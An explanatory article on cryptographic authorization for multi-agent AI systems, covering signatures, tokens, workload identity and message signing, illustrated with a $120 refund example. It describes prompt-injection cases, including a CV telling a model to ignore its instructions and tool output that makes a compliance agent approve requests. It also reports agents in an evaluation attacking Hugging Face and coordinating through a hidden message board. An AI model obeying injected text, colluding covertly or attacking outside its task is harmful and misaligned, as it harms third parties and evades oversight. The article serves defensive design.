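# Signed authorization for the messages, shared memory and handoffs between AI agents

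## Signatures, permissions and the ways AI agents coordinate

Signed authorization is a way to control what computer programs may do. Someone with authority over a resource writes a permission as data and signs it with a cryptographic key. A program that wants to use the resource presents the permission, and the system guarding the resource checks the signature and terms before acting. Websites and cloud services have long used this method, and engineers are now applying it to AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, run code or pay out money, for example.

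An agent instance is one running session of an agent, and several instances may share the same model. Large jobs now use many instances. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that in one demonstration, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. No person could read everything that so many agents exchange in that time, which is a large part of the appeal of checking it by rule. People, agents and services in such a system can all hold keys and receive permissions, and "principal" means any of them.

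### Messages, shared memory and handoffs

The simplest way for one agent to influence another is to send it a message. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that developers start with an arrangement in which a lead agent splits up a job, sends each piece to a subagent and combines their reports. As the number of agents grows, a router can take over delivery. Agents then publish messages under a topic, and the router sends them to every agent subscribed to that topic, so the sender may not know which agents receive them.

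Agents that share memory read and write one persistent store instead of addressing messages to each other. The store can be a database, a folder of files or a single document. In Anthropic's example of a research team, an agent reading academic papers notes the name of an important researcher, and another agent covering industry finds the note and starts looking into that researcher's company. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version, in which subagents search error logs, metrics and support tickets in parallel on a shared filesystem. An entry can stay in the store for a long time, and the instance that wrote it may have ended before anyone reads it.

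A handoff transfers a task from one agent to another, with its context and whatever authority the task needs. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a customer-service agent that gets a refund question can call a tool named "transfer_to_refund_agent", and the refund agent takes over. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent sees the entire conversation by default, and a developer who wants it to see less has to add a filter, such as one that removes earlier tool calls. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes an alternative in which the original agent calls the specialist as a tool, gets an answer back and stays responsible for the reply. The choice matters for permissions because, after a handoff, the agent that pays the refund may have only a transcript from which to judge whether the refund is authorized.

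### How one agent's text steers another

All of these routes carry text, and text is also how people give language models their instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why it is so hard to stop a model from treating other text as instructions. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model only predicts what comes next in a run of text, so a sentence in a document can affect it much as a sentence from its user would. David C gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

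*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection as instructions that a third party inserts into the data or environment an AI model processes, to manipulate the model's output or harm the user.

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reports a benchmark on which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Stronger attackers do better, though. Kurakin's team at Google DeepMind set groups of AI agents to search for injections that would make a model call an irrelevant tool. Once the attackers had used their full budget, they succeeded in about a third of the scenarios even against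 the most robust model tested. The team had switched off the defences that normally surround the model, so a deployed product should do better, though it is hard to say how much.

With several agents, injected text can reach its final target indirectly. Paul and Nandy (2026) trace a case through a six-agent workflow in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. A tool returns text containing an order to approve all requests. The compliance agent, whose job is to catch violations, reads the text and issues an approval. The lead agent trusts the compliance agent, so it passes the approval along without checking it.

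Paul and Nandy also used the messages between agents to attack a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. Some of their messages imitated the format of system instructions, and others were long enough to push the receiving agent's real instructions out of its context window. Agents acted outside their permitted role in 31% of attempts. That figure is probably too high for current systems, because the models were old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3) and Paul and Nandy reported the worst of the three models' results for each attack. Attackers can still use messages in this way, and they can also plant text in shared memory for agents to find later (memory poisoning). *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how contamination then spreads through messages, shared stores and the data that agents pass to tools.

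Some of this influence is useful. The note about the researcher was written to steer the industry agent, and it did. A system that stopped agents from steering one another would also stop them from cooperating. The realistic aims are to know whose text an agent is reading and to limit what the agent can do as a result.

### Hashes, signatures, logs and tokens

Ghosh (2026) gives an example in *PCM*. Agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81 and says that Alice, who has the authority to approve refunds, has approved up to $200 for this order. B is able to pay, but has to decide whether it should.

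Most of the cryptographic tools B can use depend on the hash, a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whatever the input's length. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In Ghosh's design, A and B each hold a copy of the form that defines a refund request, and every request identifies the form by its hash. If somebody edits A's copy so that the amount is in dollars instead of cents, its hash no longer matches B's, and B can refuse the request before any money moves.

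Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't prove who sent a message. A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key. The sender computes a tag t = MAC(k, m) from the key k and the message m, and the receiver, who has the same k, recomputes the tag and compares. HMAC, the most common kind, computes the tag with a hash function. A MAC suits a service that only checks tags it issued itself, since no one else needs the key. The authorization service built in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), for example, tags the permissions it issues and verifies the tags when agents present them. A MAC is weaker evidence between two parties, because anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If A and B share a key and later dispute the refund, B cannot prove to an auditor that A asked for it, because B could have written the request itself.

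A digital signature uses two keys. A signs a message with a private key, s = Sign(sk, m), and anyone who has the matching public key can run Verify(pk, m, s), which succeeds only if that private key signed exactly those bytes. The usual security requirement is that an attacker who has obtained signatures on any messages it likes still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. Ghosh assumes that Ed25519, the signature scheme in *PCM*, meets this requirement. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard, says that a signature can show a third party that the claimed signatory produced it, which a shared key cannot do. If A signs the refund request, the auditor can settle the dispute by verifying the signature.

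An append-only log makes later tampering with any part of its history detectable. It is usually built as a tree of hashes. The operator hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, the root, which the operator signs. Altering an old entry changes the root, so anyone who kept the earlier root can expose the change. Proving that a particular entry is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, so 20 are enough for a million entries. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, works this way. A company could log Alice's approvals in the same way, so that later changing $200 to $2,000 would be detectable.

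The last piece is the capability token, a signed, unforgeable statement that its holder may do a specified thing within stated limits. Ghosh expresses Alice's approval as a token that lets A request refunds of at most $200 on order 81 for one hour, but doesn't let A pass the permission on. Other tokens, such as macaroons and Biscuit, let a holder add restrictions before passing them on but never remove any, a property called attenuation. If A held a $200 token of this kind, it could make a $120 one for another agent, but a $250 one would fail the check.

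### Four questions about one refund

Suppose A signs the refund request with its own key and B finds the signature valid. B has then established two of the four things it needs to know.

| Question | In the refund example | Does A's valid signature answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sent this? | Did the request come from A? | Yes, if only A can use A's key |
| Has anyone altered it? | Did A really write "$120" and "order 81"? | Yes, for any change after signing |
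| Was the sender allowed to do this? | May A request $120 on order 81? | No |
| Is it true? | Did Alice approve up to $200? | No |

The "yes" answers match the two assurances in NIST's *Digital Signatures*, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. But a signature identifies only a key, so if two agent instances share the key, or another program on the same machine can reach it, B cannot tell which of them sent the request. It also protects against alteration only from the moment of signing, so if A misread $12 as $120, the signed request contains the wrong amount. A bare signature also doesn't expire. Somebody can record A's request and present it again tomorrow (a replay), and the signature will still be valid. If B doesn't check for repeats, it pays $240 in all, although each request on its own is under Alice's limit.

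Permission and truth are easy to confuse in this example because the statement in doubt is itself about permission. A's signature covers the whole message, including the claim that Alice approved refunds up to $200, but it lets B verify only that A made that claim. If Alice had signed the approval herself, or a service that recorded her answer had signed it, B could check that signature without having to believe A. More generally, Ghosh points out that authenticating the sender doesn't help when the sender is the one in doubt, so in *PCM* each claim carries evidence recorded by someone other than the agent.

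A valid permission doesn't show that the reason given for a request is true. Suppose Alice did approve, but A justifies the refund by saying the parcel never arrived, when it did. The request comes from A, hasn't been altered and is within the limit, but the refund is still wrong. A parcel may also really be lost when the agent reporting the loss has no permission to request anything.

### Who might be behind a bad request

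How much the checks are worth to B depends on who is trying to get the $120.

An outsider with no key can send B a request in A's name, change a genuine request in transit, or record one and send it again. B can catch the forgery and the change by checking the signature, but to stop the repeat it needs an extra rule, such as keeping a list of the requests it has already paid. An outsider who steals a credential is harder to stop. When Dantuluri and Sundi tied each token to the identity of the agent it was for, a stolen token failed unless the thief could also present that agent's identity. But it may be easiest for the outsider to write something that A will read, instead of attacking the cryptography.

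An authorized agent can still be misled by text. Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to refund $120, and A composes and signs the request. Both the signature and the permission are valid. (The compliance agent in Paul and Nandy's case would likewise have put a genuine signature on its tainted approval.) Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority but someone else directs how it uses that authority. David C thinks language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should focus on limiting the damage. In the refund example, Alice's terms limit the loss to $200 per request, on one order, within one hour, whereas a standing permission to issue refunds would have put every order at risk. Dantuluri and Sundi turn this into a test of the whole system, which passes only if an agent cannot exceed the authority it was given even when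 an attacker completely controls its output.

Agents can also misbehave without an outsider misleading them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents influenced one another through a hidden message board they had made from filenames in an internal package manager, and one reasoned that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it". OpenAI had disabled its monitoring for these evaluations and was using models with reduced refusals, and Anderson treats the lessons as somewhat speculative.

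B cannot tell a misled agent from a misbehaving one, because both have the same key and the same valid permission, but the two need different remedies. Screening what A reads might catch the customer's email, but it would do little about an agent that invents an approval for its own reasons. Such an agent may also look for a way to reach the money without going through B.

The signer is the service or process that holds a private key and decides what to sign. Ghosh gives no agent access to a key, since any agent that reads web pages and emails may come under an attacker's control, and suggests running the signer as a different user or on a different machine. Agent A writes its request and the signer signs it. This protects the key from A, but anyone who takes over the signer can produce a request from A, an approval from Alice and a log entry recording both, and B will accept them all. Ghosh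 says the protocol doesn't protect against this. The signer is part of the trusted base, the parts of a system that must behave correctly for its guarantees to hold. Independent witnesses who countersign the log's root can expose a signer that rewrites old entries or shows different histories to different readers, but they can't detect an approval that was false when the signer first recorded it, because the log still looks consistent.

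## Proving which agent is acting and what it may do

B can use a signature to identify A only if it already knows which public key belongs to A. Companies have the same problem with ordinary software, where thousands of programs call one another. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, finds that standards bodies have mostly treated agents as software of this kind ("workloads") rather than as a new type of user. SPIFFE gives a running program an identity, and OAuth Token Exchange can record that the program is acting for a particular person.

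### Giving a running program an identity

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open specification, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. *AIP* (2026) reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, and *AI Identity* reports that Block uses it with OAuth.

An administrator first registers an identity, written as an address such as spiffe://shop.example/support-agent, and the properties a process must have to receive it. These can include the user account it runs under, the fingerprint of its container image (the packaged program) and the cloud machine it runs on. SPIRE runs a small helper program on every machine. When agent A starts, it requests an identity from the helper without sending a password or a name, because SPIFFE's specification defines the certificate request as an empty message. The helper determines which process is calling and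 compares it with the registered properties. A rogue program on the same machine can also request an identity, but it receives A's only if it matches those properties.

If A matches, it receives an identity document, usually an X.509 certificate or a JSON Web Token (JWT). An X.509 certificate, the format websites use, comes with a private key, and A proves that it holds the key when it connects to another service. A JWT is a short signed list of named fields, including A's identity and the token's audience, which is the service A intends to show it to. A service that receives the token checks the signature against the public keys for A's part of the network and rejects the token if the audience is some other service.

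This machinery may be impractical for agents that exist for only a few seconds. *AIP* argues that certificates take too long to issue for agents created on the fly, and that operators have to run dedicated servers. It promotes an alternative but concedes that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for long-running services.

### Recording that the agent acts for Alice

Suppose A now calls the company's refund service without going through B. With SPIFFE, the service can learn that the caller is A, but not that A is working for Alice. OAuth, the usual way for people to let one program use another on their behalf, has an extension for this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program trades one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols, approved it after public review.

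The exchange can produce a token for either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token names only Alice, so the refund service cannot distinguish A from her. A delegation token names both Alice and A.

To get a delegation token, A sends the company's authorization server a token about Alice (the subject token) and one about itself (the actor token), and says which service it wants to use. Alice's token may contain a "may_act" field naming A as someone who can act for her. The server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy and issues a new one. Adapted to the refund, the worked example by Jones and colleagues would give a token with these contents:

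```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "exp": 1796432400,
  "scope": "refunds",
  "sub": "alice@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/support-agent" }
}
```

The refund service verifies the signature of the issuer ("iss"), then checks that "aud" contains its own address, that the expiry time in "exp" hasn't passed, and that "scope" covers refunds. It then decides whether the agent in "act" may request the refund on behalf of the person in "sub". If the task has passed through several agents, the earlier ones can appear nested inside "act", but the service must ignore them when it decides on access.

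The token doesn't contain the $200 limit or the order number, 81. Its scope is a list of words, and each service defines what those words mean. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes authenticating every tool call separately, points out that SPIFFE and Token Exchange carry no policy about a call's arguments. Alice's limit therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a capability token or a rule inside the refund service.

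Token Exchange also leaves several security decisions to whoever deploys it. The authorization server may leave A out of the new token. The new token may also be a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. To prevent that, the company can add another standard such as DPoP, which requires A to prove with each request that it has the right private key. Revoking Alice's original token doesn't automatically revoke the new one, which is a good reason to make the new one expire quickly.

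### What counts as the same agent

The refund service treats a process as the same agent as yesterday if it qualified for the same registered identity, regardless of its model, prompt or intentions. Suppose A loads its instructions from a database, and somebody changes "refund damaged goods only" to "keep the customer happy". A will behave quite differently but get the same identity, because its container image and user account haven't changed. If the administrator registered the image's fingerprint, however, a harmless one-line fix to the program will stop A getting its identity until somebody updates the registration.

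Two copies of A with the same properties also get the same identity. If a developer runs A and a compliance agent in one process, they share an identity too, because SPIFFE identifies processes. The developer has to run them in separate processes and register each one if the refund service needs to distinguish them.

An agent's behaviour can't prove its identity, because an agent may act differently each time it gets the same prompt, as *AI Identity* notes. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE identity while running a compromised model.

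Some newer designs drop the registered properties and make the key itself the identity. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an agent's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its public key, so the system treats whoever has the private key as that agent. In a simulation, an attack using requests without a key failed 20% of the time without a defence, because the model happened to refuse, and every time once the system required a key. This is the expected result of checking for a missing key, and the check doesn't help against an agent that has a key and bad instructions.

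### Tying identity to an agent's tools

How much harm an agent can do depends more on its tools than on most of what SPIFFE checks, and those tools can change while the agent runs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent certified to write code and run tests. The agent adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials remain valid even though it can now reach the internet.

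Zhou's remedy is to put a fingerprint of the tool list in the agent's certificate:

H = SHA-256(canonical list of each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions)

"Canonical" means in a fixed order and format, so the same tools always give the same hash. Before granting access, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses if it differs from the one in the certificate. The certificate also names the model. The hash doesn't cover conversation history or memories, so an agent that has just read a malicious email still matches its certificate.

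Zhou tested the system on five agents working together on research tasks, using real calls to Claude models. It detected all seven attacks, which included adding a tool, replacing a tool's code, switching the model and altering the log. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs and added about 10 milliseconds to runs that took about a minute. OAuth detected none of the attacks, but that comparison is not very informative, since OAuth isn't designed to notice a new tool and has no log to tamper with.

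The model-switching test checked only the model's reported name. The certificate named Claude Sonnet 4, the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system caught the mismatch. A host that ran Haiku but reported Sonnet would pass, so a valid certificate doesn't prove which model ran. Zhou addresses this by rerunning the declared model on some of the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. This depends on the model producing similar outputs each time, and models vary widely in how consistently they do so. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, repeated runs of Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and those of Kimi K2.5 only 0.169, while outputs from different providers' models averaged 0.114.

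Replay also gives only a statistical guarantee. If a substitute model fails the comparison on a fraction p of prompts, it passes n random checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, Zhou can be 99% confident that p is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is about 9% for 50 checks. An attacker who wants one bad refund in every thousand would be well below that limit. Special hardware can do better by signing a measurement of the loaded software and model weights, but Zhou says most online model services don't provide it.

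The tool check doesn't stop prompt injection, because the injected text changes how an agent uses its tools without changing which tools it has. Zhou's log can help investigators find where the text came in, but only after the attack. Zhou covers nine other attacks on the certificates and logs only with automated unit tests, and says these check the algorithm but not its resistance to real attackers.

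The hash is also less informative for some tools. For a closed-source tool, it covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash. And if one of the tools can run arbitrary code, a matching hash is little help in predicting what the agent will do next.

### Who holds the key

SPIFFE's helper gives A a certificate along with its private key, unencrypted so that A can use it. Even if the language model never sees the key, A's process has it, and a tool that runs commands in that process or under the same user account may be able to read it. Instructions in a customer's email could then lead A to run a "diagnostic" that sends the key to an attacker. The attacker can act as A from another machine until the certificate expires or someone revokes it, and monitoring A's machine won't reveal that activity.

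The alternative is a separate signer, as in Ghosh's design. SPIFFE is developing a version, still at the "incubating" stage, in which a trusted broker fetches keys for the programs it represents. The broker might identify A by its process number, for example, and SPIFFE's server must verify for itself that the process exists. When A stops, the broker must delete everything it received for A. This keeps the key away from A only if the broker uses the key on A's behalf instead of handing it over.

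In *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, Michalak (2026) treats the agent's whole process as untrusted and puts a gateway between it and the services it calls. The agent presents a signed permission, called an envelope. The gateway checks that the signature is valid, the policy behind the permission is still current, the session is active and the permission covers the requested action. It then allows or refuses the action and, in either case, signs a receipt with a key the agent cannot reach. The gateway verifies the envelope's signature against a public key registered for the agent. The agent must not be able to use the matching private key either, because it could then write its own permissions.

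Neither arrangement stops the $120 refund that A requests because of a malicious email. Either A signs the request with its own key, or the signer signs it because the amount is within Alice's limit.

Moving the key to a separate signer limits what else the attacker can do. An attacker with A's key can sign a request for $5,000 and hope the refund service misses it, but a signer that knows Alice's limit can refuse to sign. Shutting A down also ends the attacker's access to the signer, whereas a copied key keeps working. These advantages depend on the signer checking what it signs. If it signs anything A sends, the attacker can have A collect signed requests to use later, unless each one expires quickly.

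### Whether the standards fit together

Dantuluri and Sundi asked whether existing standards could jointly control an agent whose model an attacker has taken over. They drew up eight requirements and judged nine standards against them. Three of the nine show how the strengths are spread:

| Requirement | SPIFFE/SPIRE | Token Exchange | Biscuit tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace authority back to a person | Partly | Yes | Yes |
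| Only narrow permissions when passing them on | No | Partly | Yes |
| Bind a credential to one workload | Yes | No | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Replace keys automatically | Yes | No | No |
| Revoke authority promptly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Keep a tamper-evident record | No | Partly | Partly |
| Decide outside the model | No | No | Yes |

No standard met all eight, and none of the three in the table fully provides prompt revocation or a tamper-evident record. These ratings are Dantuluri and Sundi's reading of the specifications, which they invite others to dispute. Two of their tables conflict on key replacement, revocation and record-keeping in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools.

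Dantuluri and Sundi also checked which of the eight protections developers get by default. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, provided none, and MCP's authorization rules provided some. They ran only LangGraph, using a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification.

Many systems lack basic identity checks. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which examined 7,973 live servers. More than 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth-enabled servers it tested had at least one authentication flaw.

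To show that the pieces can work together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines of Python. It issues each agent a short-lived token tied to the agent's identity and limited to its task. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks that the token is genuine and unrevoked, that the right agent is presenting it, and that it covers the action.

The broker stopped all four kinds of attack the researchers had defined, while a system they built to imitate common practice stopped none. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised subagent could take an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 actions in the environment when agents shared one broad credential. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

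These results support the design less strongly than they appear to. A program that checks every action against a short list will confine an agent to that list, so the figure of 1.5 mostly reflects how small the simulated tasks were. The broker also uses simplified imitations of SPIFFE and Token Exchange inside one program, so the tests don't show that real products from different suppliers would work together. The tests didn't use a live model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code.

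One of the four attacks was the confused deputy, but the broker only stops a misled agent from exceeding its token's permissions, so it would still allow the $120 refund.

### Drafts on agent identity

Several people have proposed more complete systems for agents to the IETF, as individual Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires within six months unless its author renews it. The IETF hasn't endorsed any of the drafts below, and none is a standard.

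*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) is among the most detailed proposals, at more than 200 pages. An agent's identifier comes from a hash of its public key, and every permission must trace back to a person or an organization. A person could, for example, let an agent read email but not send it, or cap its daily spending. Singla treats preventing prompt injection as out of scope and relies on revocation to limit how long a hijacked agent can keep acting.

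Version 03, dated 10 June 2026, expires on 12 December unless Singla renews it. In the April version, Singla wrote that the W3C, the web's main standards body, had registered the identifier format and that the protocol met a NIST assurance level. In version 03, Singla requests the registration and no longer claims that the protocol conforms to NIST's guidelines.

The IETF's records list Michalak's AgentROA draft as expired and archived in October 2026, with no revision since April. Michalak's company, Nivalto (2026), has also filed an intellectual-property disclosure on it as a patent holder or applicant, which might deter others from building on it.

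The names of these proposals are also unsettled. *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026), a different proposal from March, expires on 17 September. *OpenA2A AIP* (Fane, 2026), which expires in February 2027, added the "OpenA2A" prefix because other drafts already used the abbreviation "AIP". Another proposal, the IETF's *AgentID*, has expired.

Other proposals would extend Token Exchange instead of replacing it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would have different kinds of token describe the acting agent in the same way, which existing specifications don't ensure. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for checking the path a permission took through several agents. McGuinness's April draft had an expiry date of 1 November, and the June draft by Prasad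 and colleagues expires on 17 December unless they renew it.

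## Signing the messages agents send each other

Once B knows which public key to expect, it can verify A's refund request, but the signature protects only the fields it covers. Ghosh's format covers all the fields B needs. With shorter identifiers, and without the optional evidence and permissions, the $120 request looks like this:

```
{
  "pcm": 0,
  "id": "0ac65318",
  "ts": "2026-12-05T10:00:00.000000Z",
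  "nonce": "705e9bb5",
  "from": { "agent": "support-agent", "run": "ec130a62", "tenant": "shop" },
  "to": { "agent": "payments-agent" },
  "intent": {
    "type": "refund.request@sha256:d8636b6f",
    "args": { "amount": 12000, "order": 81 }
  },
  "sig": { "key": "shop-signer", "sig": "..." }
}
```

The amount is in cents. "Run" identifies A's current session, and "tenant" separates customers who share a signer. A fills in the sender, the recipient and the request. The signer signs only if the named sender is the session requesting the signature. It adds the ID, the time and the one-time number (nonce) itself, so A can't give a message a future date to keep it valid longer. The signature covers every field except "sig".

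Each field blocks a different attack:

| Field | What an attacker can do without it |
| --- | --- |
| Sender ("from") | Use another agent with the same signer to request the refund, and let B assume that A asked |
| Recipient ("to") | Forward the request to a second payments agent, which also pays |
| Task ("type") | Present a question about whether order 81 qualifies for a refund as a request to pay it |
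| Body ("args") | Change $120 to $200, which is still within Alice's limit |
| Time ("ts") | Hold the request back and deliver it for the first time weeks later, after the shop has settled the matter another way |
| One-time number ("id" and "nonce") | Send the request again a minute later, when B can't tell a copy from a second genuine request |

Before signing, Ghosh also adds the label "pcm.message.v0" to the bytes of a message, or "pcm.grant.v0" to the bytes of a permission. The signer uses the same key for both, and the label stops an attacker from passing off a signature on one as a signature on the other. The label isn't sent with the message, so B adds it again when verifying, and rejects any message that already contains one.

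*End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a signed message with no recipient field. The missing field matters less inside an encrypted session, because the receiver compares the message's author with the agent that sent it. If B forwarded A's request to another agent, the names wouldn't match. But the draft also allows unencrypted messages and doesn't require that comparison for them. If B forwarded the request unencrypted to a second payments agent, that agent would have no record of it and could accept it.

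### What the receiver checks

Chapman requires six checks, in a fixed order, before the receiver acts on a message. With a recipient check added, they work like this for the refund:

1. B parses the message and rejects it if a field is missing or has the wrong type.
2. B verifies the signature with a key it already trusts.
3. B confirms that the message names it as the recipient. If the message came through an encrypted session, B also confirms that the author is the agent that sent it.
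4. B rejects the message if it has expired.
5. B rejects the message if it has already accepted one with the same sender and ID.
6. B confirms that its own settings allow this kind of request.

B verifies signatures before recording IDs because otherwise an attacker who saw A's request in transit could send a forgery with the same ID first, and B would then reject the real request. Passing all six checks doesn't prove that Alice approved the refund or that the parcel was lost. Chapman says receivers that move money need separate controls.

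Chapman's own software got the expiry check wrong at first. A message could state both a lifetime in seconds and a final date, but the software checked only the date if there was one. A sender could therefore keep a short-lived message valid indefinitely by adding a distant date. The signature didn't prevent this, because the sender had signed the date too. Chapman found the mistake by running test cases written from the specification instead of the code.

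### Remembering messages after a restart

B has to store the ID of each message it accepts only until that message expires, because the expiry check rejects any copy that arrives later. If B accepts messages for five minutes after signing and receives ten a second, it needs to store about 3,000 IDs.

B can't keep this list only in working memory. Suppose it pays the refund, crashes and restarts two minutes later with an empty list. If someone then resends a recorded copy of the request, the copy is still fresh, so B pays again. A second payment can also happen if the company runs two copies of B with separate lists. Ghosh therefore requires all copies of a receiver to share one record, and assumes that their clocks roughly agree with the signer's.

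B should also save the ID before paying, because a crash between paying and saving could make it pay twice. If B loses the list, it can refuse every message signed before the restart, with a margin for clock differences, though this will also reject some genuine requests.

These rules stop a message from taking effect twice, but A can still request the same refund in two separate messages. If A gets no answer and writes a new request, that request has a new ID and passes the checks. The refund needs its own identifier, which A includes in every attempt so that the refund service can recognize a repeated request.

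### Messages that wait in a queue

Agents often leave messages for each other in a queue because the receiver may be busy or not running. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind secure websites, protects a message only while it travels over a connection. The queue's server decrypts each message it receives, so anyone who can alter the queue's contents can change the amount before B reads it. B then collects the altered message over another encrypted connection, which does not reveal the change.

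AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends that the sending agent sign the message itself and that the receiving agent check the signature when it collects the message. AWS advises against sharing one encryption key among all agents, because a single leak would expose every message. It considers TLS and ordinary authentication sufficient for most direct calls between agents in the same trust zone.

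Waiting also uses up a message's lifetime. Chapman requires the receiver to make its checks both when a message arrives and when it takes the message out of the queue. With a five-minute limit, a request that waits overnight will fail. The company could allow 24 hours instead, but at ten messages a second B would have to store 864,000 IDs, and an attacker who intercepted a request would have a day to deliver it.

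### Agreeing on the exact bytes

A signature covers bytes, and there are many ways to write the same JSON object as bytes. These two lines have the same meaning:

```
{"order": 81, "amount": 1.2e4}
{"amount":12000,"order":81}
```

If A signs the first line, and B's software reads it and writes out the second to verify the signature, the check fails even though nobody has tampered with the message. The documentation for *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a Rust library for agent messaging, gives the example of common JSON tools in Rust and Python, which order fields differently.

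The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS, RFC 8785) defines one way to write each object. It sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and fixes the form of every number and string. JCS turns both lines above into the second one.

Two programs can also read the same bytes differently. Suppose a message contains "amount" twice, first as 12000 and then as 20000. The program that checks the limit might use the first value while the program that pays uses the second. Ghosh's receivers reject duplicate names for this reason. They also reject numbers such as 1e400, which some JSON software reads as infinity and other software treats as an error.

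Chapman advises against decimal fractions, which are a known cause of mismatched encodings, so it makes sense to send money as whole cents. Chapman's own software sorts fields with simpler code instead of a full JCS library. This code produces correct output on the published test cases but may differ from JCS for some numbers.

### What current protocols sign

The two main agent protocols don't sign each message. Agent2Agent (A2A), which carries messages between agents, lets an agent publish a signed Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's name, network address, skills and login requirements. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide published by the foundation that hosts the protocol, describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that work meant for that agent goes to the attacker. A signature over the card's JCS encoding exposes the change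 if the client checks it. AG2's *Card Signing* describes a toolkit in which developers have to turn on both signing and checking. Even if the signature is valid, the client still has to decide whether it trusts the organization behind the key.

The card's signature doesn't cover the messages that follow. In Ghumare's example, the client sends a bearer token with its message, which has an ID but no signature. The receiving agent can check the token at the time but gets no lasting proof of what the caller wrote. A2A agents must also try at least once to deliver a notification and may deliver it more than once, so Ghumare tells developers to make repeats harmless.

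The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorization optional. A client that uses authorization over HTTP sends an access token with every request, and the server checks the token's audience. Even if the issuer signed the token, that signature doesn't cover the request, so anyone who can change the request can change its arguments without invalidating the signature.

The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) tightened authorization, and the protocol's August roadmap includes finalizing DPoP, which would make a stolen token useless without the client's private key. But DPoP signs a request's method and address, not its body, so it wouldn't protect the refund amount. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes wrapping each MCP message in a signed envelope with a timestamp and a nonce.

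Developers can add signatures to either protocol when it runs over HTTP. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) let a sender choose which parts of a request to sign and list them in a header:

```
POST /refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.shop.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:...:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");
    created=1796428800;nonce="705e9bb5";keyid="support-agent"
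Signature: sig1=:...:
```

This signature covers the method, the server, the path and a hash of the body. B has to recompute that hash and compare it with the header. If A left "content-digest" off the list of signed parts, the signature would remain valid after someone changed the amount. B should therefore reject any signature that doesn't cover the parts it needs, even if the signature is valid.

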